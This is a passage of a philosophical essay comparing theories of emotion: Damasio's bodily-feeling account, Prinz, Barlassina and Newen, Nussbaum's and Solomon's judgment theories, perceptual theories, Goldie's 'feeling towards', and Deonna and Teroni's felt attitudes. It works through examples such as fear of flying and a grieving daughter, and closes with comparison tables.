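Damasio anticipated part of the problem in 1994, when he proposed that people feel the bodily change together with an image of whatever caused it. He explained that this connection lets people do more than react automatically when a predator appears. Someone who knows that a certain animal frightens them can avoid the places where it lives, be careful around similar animals, and remember any weakness they noticed.

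Having two images at once isn't enough to connect them, because a frightened person perceives many things at once. In *The Role of Bodily Perception in Emotion*, Barlassina and Newen (2014) describe a man who sees a barking dog running at him. He also sees a tree he could climb and objects he could use to defend himself, yet he is afraid only of the dog.

Damasio's fuller account rules out the tree as the object of the feeling, because the dog set off the bodily change and the tree did not. He proposed that some neurons keep track of the order of these events. But this makes the object of a feeling the same as its cause, and the woman in bed is afraid of a burglar, not of a noise. The account gives the right answer if the noise made her think of a burglar and this thought made her heart race. But if her heart jumped at the noise and the thought came a moment later, the account implies that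 her fear is about the noise.

Barlassina and Newen illustrate the problem with a story. Eric is reading a newspaper in a bar when he hears a man shouting obscenities at his wife, Louise, who is standing at the counter. His pulse quickens and his face reddens. He turns, sees a customer called Alex next to her, and grabs him by the throat. But the shouting came from Pete the Runt, who was hiding behind the counter. Eric is therefore angry with Alex, even though Pete caused his anger.

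They use the story against Jesse Prinz, but it is a problem for Damasio too. He could answer that the sound of the insults set off the anger and that Eric believes the voice was Alex's. That seems right, but it means a belief directs the anger at Alex. The order in which Eric's brain formed its images isn't enough to direct it at him.

The philosopher Shargel avoids the problem by denying that emotions have true objects. He draws on experiments in which people seemed to be mistaken about what their emotions were about, and argues that there was nothing for them to be mistaken about. He thinks any episode of fear makes all apparently dangerous things seem more dangerous. His view would suit Damasio, since a bodily feeling could then affect a person's judgments without being about anything outside the body. It also fits Ellis's angry leader, but it fits the woman less well. Lying awake, she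 may start to worry about money too, but finding the cat gives her a reason to stop fearing a burglar, not to stop worrying about money.

### Prinz's reply: the body as a danger alarm

Prinz thinks Damasio concedes too much by adding a mental evaluation to the bodily changes. In "Embodied Emotions", his chapter in *Thinking about Feeling*, he argues that an emotion is just a perception of bodily changes, and that this perception can itself represent danger or loss. Prinz's "emotion" is therefore closer to Damasio's "feeling", except that it can be unconscious.

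Prinz's argument depends on the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory of representation. In *Gut Reactions*, Prinz explains that smoke is a reliable sign of fire but doesn't represent it, because smoke can't be wrong. On this theory, a mental representation is a state that learning or evolution has "set up to be set off" by something. Similarly, people install a smoke alarm to detect fires, so it is wrong when steam from a shower sets it off. The alarm reacts directly only to what enters its casing, but it warns people about the fire, not about the casing.

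Prinz applies this to fear in the following steps:

1. A sudden loud noise, a looming object or a loss of support produces a characteristic set of changes in the body.
2. The brain perceives these changes.
3. These triggers have this effect on us because they tend to be dangerous.
4. The perception of the changes therefore has the function of detecting danger, and so it represents danger.

Fear doesn't require the concept of danger, so babies and animals can be afraid. Prinz doubts that we evolved fear to detect changes in our blood vessels, since it isn't clear how knowing that they are constricting would help. People add new triggers for their emotions throughout life, including thoughts, and Prinz imagines these triggers stored in a mental file. An offshoot of the file for anger might contain examples of injustice, and anger triggered by one of these is indignation.

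Prinz says that a thought in such a file causes the emotion without being part of it. He compares the thought to the nerve fibres that carry signals from an injury, which nobody considers part of the pain. He adds that someone who mistakes a shadow for a bug can stay afraid after glimpsing it. This shows that the fear can continue without the original perception, but the person may still be thinking about bugs.

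Prinz's theory requires danger to cause bodily changes that other situations don't. He relies on experiments from around 1990 that seemed to show a distinct bodily pattern for each of six basic emotions, but the later meta-analysis of 202 experiments found no such patterns. If insults and hard exercise produce much the same changes as danger, it is unclear why perceiving those changes should represent danger. Prinz can say that the cause of the changes makes the difference, as it does between sunburn and windburn, which may look the same. But then two people could have exactly the same bodily feeling and only one of them be afraid, because fear would differ from anger only in how the feeling came about.

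Prinz also has to explain why fatigue isn't an emotion. He answers that fatigue and starvation are states of the organism, whereas emotions represent a relation between the organism and its surroundings that matters for its well-being. Barlassina and Newen reply that pressure in the ears warns people about unhealthy surroundings, and that evolution probably gave us the sensation for that reason. Ear pressure would then be an emotion by Prinz's standard, which is absurd.

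Even if Prinz is right that the woman's bodily feeling represents danger, he has explained only the formal object of fear. The feeling doesn't represent the burglar in particular, since a burglar is only one of many dangers. Prinz says that a separate thought represents the burglar, and that this thought causes and sustains the feeling. Eric's anger at Alex is a counterexample to this too. Prinz sometimes says instead that the thought is part of the emotion, but then the emotion is no longer only a perception of the body.

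### Barlassina and Newen's reply: one combined state

Barlassina and Newen accept that bodily changes help produce emotions, but they think an emotion is a single state that combines a perception of the body with a representation of something outside it. An explorer who meets a lion sees it and feels her heart race, and these perceptions merge into one experience of fearing the lion. Her fear is about the lion because seeing the lion is part of it. Guilt, shame and jealousy also include a belief, such as that one has done harm.

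This explains Eric's mistake. His brain had to combine its perception of his angry body with something, and it selected Alex, the most obvious candidate. Eric had good reason to be angry with Alex, although Alex had done nothing.

Barlassina and Newen's evidence from the brain concerns disgust. Studies link it to the front of the insula, which receives both signals from the body and information about the outside world. This suggests that disgust involves more than sensing the body, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of information merge into one state. People without an insula still have feelings, so any merging that emotions require must be able to happen elsewhere. Barlassina and Newen admit they can't yet say how the merging works.

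They think Damasio's account is wrong because it treats the brain's images of the body and the object as separate. They say guilt doesn't feel like an ache next to a belief. Many people would probably agree, but it is hard to tell by introspection whether two things have merged or merely occur together. When the woman finds the cat, she stops believing in the burglar but her heart keeps pounding, so the bodily response can at least continue without the belief.

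### Fear, pride, gratitude and hunger compared

The table applies the three replies to four cases.

| Case | Damasio | Prinz | Barlassina and Newen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of a burglar | About the burglar only if the thought of him set off the bodily change | The feeling represents danger, and a separate thought represents the burglar | About the burglar, because the thought of him is part of the fear |
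| Pride in a child | Connects the feeling to the child, but doesn't make it pride | A bodily feeling that thoughts of the child's success set off | Includes the belief that the child has done well |
| Long-standing gratitude | Covers only the moments when the person feels it | A tendency to have certain bodily feelings | Covers only the moments when the person feels it |
| Hunger | An experience of the body, with no second image needed | Represents the body, so it isn't an emotion | Not an emotion, because it needs no outside object |

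Damasio's reply doesn't explain what makes a feeling pride rather than sadness. A mother watching her son graduate may have tears in her eyes and a tight throat. Damasio can connect this bodily state with the sight of her son, but she might have the same bodily state and see the same thing if she were sad that he was leaving home. Her feeling is pride because she thinks he has achieved something and because he is her son. Damasio's account therefore includes the particular object but not the formal object, while Prinz's includes only the formal object. Barlassina and Newen include both, but only by making a belief part of pride. Since beliefs consist of concepts, pride would then be partly a thought even in the narrow sense.

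Gratitude is a problem for theories of emotion in the ordinary sense. Prinz says lasting emotions are tendencies to have bodily responses, just as seafood can sicken Sally without her being sick all the time. He thinks someone who claimed to be in love but never showed any bodily response would be insincere or confused. Hacker says love is a lasting concern for someone, and gratitude seems similar. If a man visited his old teacher in hospital every week because she once paid for his studies, most people would call him grateful even if he never felt a warm glow. But a theory of feelings doesn't have to explain the years in which he felt nothing in particular.

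Hunger fits Damasio's theory much better. Hacker describes it as a combination of a sensation and a desire for food, and lists several ways such appetites differ from emotions. Hunger is felt in a particular part of the body, and usually the stronger the sensation, the stronger the desire. It goes away after a meal and comes back. It also needs no particular belief, whereas a mother can't be proud of her son without thinking well of him. Hacker adds that nobody can be hungry for dessert but not for the main course. A child who refuses potatoes and asks for ice cream may seem to be a counterexample, but Hacker could say that the child wants ice cream and isn't hungry.

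Hunger is about the world as well as the body, because it is a desire for something outside the body. But any food will do, and the hungry person doesn't have to think of a particular meal. Damasio can therefore describe hunger without adding a second image, as an experience of the body's need that makes the person want to eat.

Bodily and emotional feelings therefore need different accounts. Hunger, thirst and pain can be experiences of the body, but fear of a burglar also needs something that represents the burglar as dangerous, and pride in a child needs something that represents the child as successful. Perception may be enough when the danger is a dog in front of us, but representing an unseen burglar or a child's success takes a thought. Damasio's 1994 account left room for this by including the thoughts that accompany the bodily feeling. Damasio and Singer's more recent description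 of emotional feelings as patterns of homeostatic changes leaves them out.

Anxiety without an object lies between the two. Hacker notes that terror can fade into anxiety about nothing in particular, and that such anxiety can turn into a specific fear. A person might wake at night with a pounding heart, feel uneasy without knowing why, and then remember the next day's exam. The bodily feeling may hardly change, but the person is now afraid of the exam. Damasio's theory can explain the unease, but only the thought of the exam can explain what the fear is about.

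## Whether emotions are judgments, perceptions or felt attitudes

If remembering an exam turns vague unease into fear of the exam, the fear may just be the thought that the exam will go badly. The American philosophers Robert Solomon and Martha Nussbaum defend views of this kind. Other philosophers compare fear to seeing, or hold that a feeling can itself be about the exam. These philosophers all use "emotion" for the whole experience, so their theories compete with Damasio's account of emotional feelings, not his account of the bodily response.

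### Emotions as judgments

In the 1970s, Solomon began arguing against James that emotions are judgments. On his view, a man who is angry with his brother judges that his brother has wronged him. In *Thinking about Feeling*, Solomon explains that these judgments need not be deliberate, conscious or in words. People judge where to put their feet as they walk, and animals judge whether something is worth chasing. An emotion also combines many judgments with desires and intentions, and it can last for years. Solomon would rather explain lifelong love than the reactions that Damasio and other neuroscientists sometimes describe, which are more or less over in 120 milliseconds.

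Solomon argues, against the view that emotion comes before cognition, that nobody can react to something without recognising it. His argument, like Lazarus's reply to Zajonc, relies on the broad sense of "cognition".

In *Emotions as Judgments of Value and Importance*, Nussbaum bases a fuller argument on her mother's death. She was lecturing in Dublin when she learned that her mother might die in a Philadelphia hospital after an operation. On the flight home she kept picturing her mother dead, and sometimes healthy, but couldn't yet accept either picture as true. When she landed and phoned the hospital, a nurse told her her mother had died twenty minutes earlier.

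Nussbaum interprets these events using the ancient Stoics' theory that judgment has two stages. First, something appears to be the case. Then the person accepts the appearance, rejects it or does neither. For example, the sun looks about a foot wide, and a child may accept this, but an adult who knows some astronomy rejects it. On the plane, it appeared to Nussbaum that she had lost her mother, but she hadn't yet accepted it. She accepted it when she saw the body, and she holds that this acceptance was her grief.

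A stranger could calmly accept that a woman called Betty Craven was dead, but Nussbaum also accepted that someone she deeply loved, who was central to her life, was gone forever. She calls such judgments "eudaimonistic", from the Greek word for a flourishing life, because they concern what matters in the life of the person who makes them.

Nussbaum then imagines telling the nurses that she knows she will never again see a person she loves deeply, but that she feels fine. She says that anyone who sincerely said this would be in denial about the loss. Accepting her own loss was itself the upheaval, because "knowing can be violent"; she didn't accept it calmly first and then begin to grieve. Grief is about someone, unlike a trembling in the hands. It has to include a recognition of the person and of how much she mattered, so Nussbaum places it in the part of the mind that recognises things.

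This explains why grief depends on how the mourner sees the dead person, but it doesn't prove that grief is a judgment. Philosophy Talk's *Emotions, Judgments, and Mattering* points out that judging that one has been wronged might cause anger without being anger. The two could still seem simultaneous if the anger followed quickly enough. It is also hard to find a counterexample to Nussbaum's claim if we assume that anyone who doesn't grieve hasn't really accepted the loss. A widow may accept for forty years that she lost the love of her life but stop grieving after ten. Nussbaum could say that the husband is no longer central to the widow's life, but the widow might disagree.

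### Grief without a body

Nussbaum denies that grief requires any particular bodily feeling. She argues that nobody would have concluded she wasn't grieving if doctors had found that her blood pressure was low throughout and her pulse never rose above sixty. While grieving, she was sometimes exhausted and sometimes unnaturally awake. Her anger often has no symptom except a headache the next day. When people say they feel that life is empty without someone, she thinks "feel" is just another word for perceive or judge.

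The variety of these sensations shows that no single one is necessary for grief, but not that someone could grieve without any of them. *Emotions are not mere judgments* likewise objects that Nussbaum plays down the feeling component of emotion. She accepts that all human emotions occur in bodies, but thinks it makes sense to imagine a god without a body who loves or is angry, as many religious thinkers have done. For Damasio, a being with no body to map or simulate could not feel anything.

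Nussbaum nevertheless welcomes much of Damasio's work, and agrees that emotions are intelligent and that people need them to make decisions. Damasio's patient Elliot, whose life fell apart after his brain operation, told his story like an uninvolved spectator. Nussbaum says he still had thoughts and even some evaluations, but no sense that his own projects were at stake. Furtak observes in *Emotion, the bodily, and the cognitive* that philosophers on her side of the debate tend to cite Damasio, while their opponents cite LeDoux's work on quick fear responses.

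But Nussbaum can't easily use Elliot's case as support. If he sincerely judged that losing his marriage was a disaster for him and felt nothing, the judgment wasn't enough for the emotion. She has to say that he didn't fully make the judgment, while Damasio can say that he made it but lacked the feeling, and the case fits either description.

Nussbaum rejects Damasio's claim that emotional feelings are about the body, and she calls his arguments for it thin and unconvincing. When she grieves, she is aware that the dead woman is *her* mother, and so is aware of herself. But it doesn't follow that her grief is about herself, let alone about her body.

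Some critics think Nussbaum goes too far, but Marrone (2025), in *Le aporie della generalizzazione*, argues that her theory is a series of truisms with only superficial links to the Stoics. Her claim that emotions involve evaluations may be a truism, since few philosophers now deny it, but her claim that grief is possible without any bodily feeling is certainly not.

### Fear of flying

Nussbaum contrasts emotions with appetites such as hunger and thirst. A thirsty sailor who knows that seawater is dangerous still wants to drink it, because thirst comes from the state of the body. She says an emotion goes away once the belief behind it really changes, so someone who learns that nobody wronged them stops being angry.

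Fear of flying doesn't seem to work like this. Suppose a passenger has read the accident statistics and believes that the flight is safer than the drive to the airport, but is terrified during take-off. The philosophers D'Arms and Jacobson call an emotion recalcitrant when it persists although the person makes a judgment that is at odds with it. The passenger's fear creates a problem for the judgment theory:

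1. Fear of flying is the judgment that flying is dangerous.
2. The passenger is afraid of flying.
3. The passenger also judges that flying is not dangerous.
4. The passenger therefore makes two contradictory judgments.

Most philosophers deny that the passenger is contradicting herself. People who notice that they hold two contradictory beliefs usually give one up or become unsure what to think. The passenger stays afraid, yet she is sure that flying is safe. She tells her friends so, books the tickets and takes her children along.

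Nussbaum accepts that the passenger contradicts herself and replies that people do this all the time. As a child, Nussbaum often heard the name of Earl Warren, the chief justice who had been governor of California, and concluded that the US Supreme Court was in California. She has known for about 45 years that it isn't, but she still catches herself working out how far her colleagues will have to travel to the Court as if it were there. She thinks beliefs about danger should be even harder to remove.

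Nussbaum's example shows that an old belief can survive alongside a new one. But she presumably corrects her mistake as soon as she remembers that the court is in Washington, whereas the passenger can keep repeating the statistics during takeoff and stay just as frightened.

Furtak asks instead whether people in such cases really believe they are safe. David Hume described a man who trembles in an iron cage hung from a high tower, although he knows he is secure. Perhaps part of him doubts that the cage will hold. Furtak borrows the philosopher Cheshire Calhoun's idea that the beliefs people can state are only a small part of how they interpret the world. This explanation is plausible for someone who has merely memorised the statistics. But if we always treat fear as proof that the person secretly believes in the danger, no example could count against the judgment theory.

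The passenger may also be afraid of something other than a crash, such as being shut in a cabin for hours. D'Arms and Jacobson themselves allow that a judgment theorist might be able to explain fear of flying without supposing that the person has conflicting beliefs. Jenefer Robinson describes a driver who once crashed after skidding on a snowy road and is now frightened by that kind of skid whether or not she is in danger. The reply works less well in this case because the driver is clearly afraid of the skid.

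### Babies and dogs

The judgment theory also seems to imply that babies and animals have no emotions. In *Thinking about Feeling*, John Deigh argues that the theory's defenders usually treat the content of an emotion as a proposition, something a complete sentence could express, and that only creatures with language can think in propositions. Yet horses flee a burning stable in terror. The Stoics denied that animals and small children have emotions, but hardly anyone would accept that now.

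Deigh says it doesn't help to suppose that the horse has the human thought without the words, because a thought that stays the same whatever words express it is what logicians mean by a proposition. He may be too quick to assume that grasping a proposition requires language. But his opponents still have to explain what the horse is thinking, if not a sentence.

Nussbaum replies by dropping the requirement of language. An animal or a baby needs only to see something as good or bad for itself and to accept that things are as they seem. When we translate what it sees into words, we make it more definite than it is. One of her examples is Lupa, a stray dog that the philosopher George Pitcher found under his toolshed. Lupa wanted the biscuits he held out but wouldn't come near him. Even years later, she cringed when she saw a man with a stick. Nussbaum, who knew the dog, thinks Lupa saw people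 as likely to hurt her.

This is a reasonable description of Lupa, but it makes the fear of flying harder for Nussbaum to explain. Lupa's fear counts as a judgment because she accepts how things seem to her. The plane seems dangerous to the passenger, but she rejects this appearance, as an astronomer rejects the appearance that the sun is a foot wide. If fear requires acceptance, her fear should end when she rejects the appearance. If seeing the plane as dangerous is enough for fear, fear is closer to perception than to judgment.

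### Emotions as perceptions of value

The philosophers Sabine Döring and Christine Tappolet hold that emotions are perceptions of value, or at least very like them. On their view, someone who fears a dog experiences it as dangerous without any reasoning, much as someone looking at a tomato sees it as red. Furtak places such theories between those that treat emotions as judgments and those that treat them as bodily sensations.

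The comparison with sight can explain the frightened passenger. In the arrowhead illusion, a person who has measured the two lines and knows they are equal still sees them as unequal. She isn't contradicting herself, because seeing the lines as unequal is different from judging that they are. In the same way, the passenger could perceive danger while judging that there is none. Laasik, who defends a perceptual theory, calls this "conflict without contradiction". The theory also allows babies and dogs to have emotions, since perceiving doesn't require language.

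Emotions could be a source of knowledge if they are like perceptions. Ronald de Sousa argues in *Thinking about Feeling* that sight informs us about our surroundings although it is subject to illusions, and that emotions inform us about values although they often mislead us. We correct both by looking for other evidence. We can check an apparent length with a ruler, but no comparable instrument shows whether an insult deserves anger. De Sousa admits that the best available check is whether our emotional responses fit together with everything else we know.

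But emotions can be justified, as Hacker argued against Damasio, whereas visual perceptions can't. The fact that a dog bit the postman is a good reason to fear it, but nobody needs a reason to see a tomato as red. In an example from the British philosopher Peter Goldie, the maggots in a piece of meat justify both someone's disgust and the judgment that the meat is disgusting, while the fact that it strikes them as disgusting justifies neither.

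This difference matters for the passenger, because her fear is in some way irrational, while seeing the lines as unequal is not. Tappolet answers that people can change what they fear through practice or therapy, but can't train themselves out of the illusion. That would explain why we might criticise someone for doing nothing about a phobia, but not why the dog's having bitten the postman is a reason for fear.

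Recalcitrant fear also affects a person's thinking more than an illusion does. Somebody who has measured the lines can forget about them, but the passenger keeps listening to the engines and is partly tempted to believe that something is wrong. Goldie warns that emotions often lead people to look for reasons to support them, so every bump may seem to confirm the danger.

Emotions also differ from perceptions in having no sense organ of their own. To be afraid of a dog, a person first has to see, hear, remember or imagine it. Someone can also be afraid of a disease they have only read about. An emotion seems to be a response to what other mental states present, whereas seeing a tomato doesn't depend on first being aware of it in some other way.

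Perceptual theorists can agree with Damasio's 1994 view that feelings are like other perceptions, but they disagree with him about what a frightened person perceives. Damasio holds that someone frightened by a dog mainly perceives their own body, while Döring and Tappolet hold that the person perceives the dog as dangerous. They can accept that the body helps produce this perception, as the eyes help produce sight.

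### Goldie's feeling towards

Laura Sizer, in *What Feelings Can't Do*, describes Joe, who is afraid of a spider in the corner although he may know it is harmless. Mary also wants the spider gone, perhaps because she believes it is dangerous, but she isn't afraid. No list of beliefs and desires seems to be enough to make someone afraid. An obvious solution is to add a bodily feeling, so that Joe's fear consists of his thoughts about the spider and a racing heart.

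Goldie calls this the "add-on" view and thinks it describes emotions wrongly. He distinguishes two kinds of feeling. A bodily feeling is about the body, as when someone feels the hairs rise on the back of their neck. A "feeling towards" is about the thing the person is afraid of, angry with or disgusted by. A woman's fear of a burglar, for example, is a feeling towards him. If she wakes in the night with her hairs standing on end, she can learn from this bodily feeling that she is afraid, and so perhaps that something frightening is nearby, but not that there is a burglar.

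People can have such feelings without noticing them. Goldie imagines someone at a conference who drums their fingers and taps their foot while a new speaker talks. They realise that the speaker irritates them only when a friend passes them a note to ask what the matter is. Their irritation was already about the speaker, rather than their own fidgeting, before they noticed it.

Goldie argues that "feeling towards" is more than a belief with a sensation added. He imagines a scientist who knows everything about the dangers of ice but has never been afraid of it. One day she falls on the ice and feels afraid of it. She doesn't learn any new fact about how slippery or hard ice is, but she now thinks of its danger in a new way, which Goldie calls thinking of it "with feeling". He modelled the story on Frank Jackson's thought experiment about a scientist who knows all the physical facts about colour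 but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees red, she seems to learn something.

The story makes it plausible that fear changes how a person thinks of danger. It doesn't rule out the add-on view, because the scientist may have kept her old belief and gained a memory of the shock and pain. Damasio could say that she has acquired a somatic marker, so that the thought of walking on ice now brings back part of her bodily response, which makes the danger vivid. Goldie would answer that the marker is a feeling of her body, whereas she is afraid of the ice. Both can describe everything that happened to her, and it is hard to think of an observation that would show who is right.

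*Goldie's Puzzling Two Feelings* (2009) also questions whether there are two distinct kinds of feeling, and objects to the idea that bodily feelings get their connection to the outside world only from other states. The philosopher Matthew Ratcliffe compares bodily feelings to touch. When someone picks up a snowball, the cold in their fingers is also how they perceive the snow. If a tight stomach can likewise be a way of perceiving a threat, then Damasio is right that the feeling is bodily, and Goldie that it is about the world.

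Sizer has a different worry, that emotions and feelings each do things the other can't. She thinks an emotion is related to the feeling of it roughly as a heart attack is related to its pain. The heart attack damages the heart, while the pain makes the person call an ambulance. Damasio makes a similar distinction, which helps him answer one of the two standard objections Kriegel describes in *Towards a New Feeling Theory of Emotion*. The objection is that if emotions are feelings, it seems nobody can have an unconscious emotion. Damasio can say that the emotion is the bodily response, which may well be unconscious. The other objection is that feeling theories leave out the cognitive side of emotion. Goldie answers it by building thought into the feeling, but then the feeling is no longer separate from thinking.

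Some philosophers say that emotional feelings are directed at values. Drummond, drawing on Goldie, holds that in an emotion we grasp a thing's significance for us. On this view, the scientist's fear is directed at the ice's danger as well as at the ice itself, which would explain how a feeling can be right or wrong about the world. But she can fear the ice without thinking about danger as such, so it is unclear whether the danger is part of what she feels or only what would make her fear appropriate.

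### Deonna and Teroni's felt attitudes

Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni of the University of Geneva take the second option. They distinguish what a mental state is about from the attitude a person takes to it. Someone can believe, doubt or hope that the shop is open. The belief is correct only if it is true, but truth is the standard for beliefs, not something the person is thinking about. Deonna and Teroni propose that danger is the standard for fear in the same way. Seeing, remembering or imagining a dog gives fear its object, and fear is an attitude to the dog that is correct only if the dog is dangerous.

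The person feels the attitude in their body. In fear, they feel their whole body getting ready to avoid the dog or keep it away. In anger, they feel ready to attack, and in shame, to hide from other people's gaze. Deonna and Teroni stress that the person experiences their body taking a stance towards something, rather than a collection of separate sensations such as a fast pulse and tight muscles. In fear, the person's attention is therefore on the dog.

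The felt-attitude view explains the passenger well. She believes flying is safe, and her fear doesn't contain the opposite belief, so she isn't contradicting herself. Her fear still seems irrational because, if flying is as safe as she believes, fear is the wrong attitude to take to it. Seeing the lines in the illusion doesn't involve any such attitude.

The felt-attitude view also answers one of Cannon's objections to James. Fear and rage may involve the same racing heart, but getting ready to flee feels different from getting ready to attack. However, a frightened person may run, freeze or fight, so fear doesn't always prepare the body for the same action. Nobody has found a distinctive bodily pattern for each emotion, and readiness to act may not provide one. Quiet emotions are even harder to explain this way, since a man who regrets never learning the piano isn't obviously ready to do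 anything.

It is also unclear why a bodily stance should count as an evaluation. A sprinter on the starting blocks feels their whole body getting ready to run, but they aren't afraid of anything. Deonna and Teroni can answer that the sprinter isn't preparing to run away from something. But to explain what "away" means, they may have to say that a frightened person sees something as a threat and the sprinter doesn't. The evaluation then seems to lie in perceiving the threat rather than in the bodily stance.

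Deonna and Teroni are closer to Damasio than the other theorists are, because they treat bodily feeling as essential to emotion. But they think that someone frightened of a dog takes an attitude towards the dog through bodily feeling, so the feeling isn't mainly about the body. Their account is meant to cover emotions in the ordinary sense, not hunger.

Solomon ended up with a similar view. In *Thinking about Feeling* he says that he had cut his theory "too thin" by leaving out bodily feelings, and he adds "judgments of the body", such as the tensing of muscles in anger, which he compares to the skills people use to keep their balance. But if tensing a muscle can be a judgment, calling emotions judgments no longer implies that they are a kind of thinking.

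The table compares these views with Damasio's. "Thought" has its narrow sense here, a state built from concepts.

| View of emotion | Is feeling separable from thought? | Is the body essential? |
|---|---|---|
| Damasio's feelings of emotion | Partly, since in 1994 he included thoughts about the cause | Yes, though the brain may only simulate the bodily state |
| Nussbaum's judgments | Bodily sensations are, but grief itself is a judgment, which in animals and babies needs no language | No |
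| Solomon's later judgments | No, because he counts bodily feelings as judgments | Yes |
| Döring and Tappolet's perceptions | Yes, as seeing is separable from believing | Not by definition |
| Goldie's feeling towards | Bodily feelings are, but feeling towards is a way of thinking of something | Not for feeling towards, though many emotions involve bodily feelings |
| Deonna and Teroni's felt attitudes | Yes, though the feeling needs a thought, perception or memory to provide its object | Yes |
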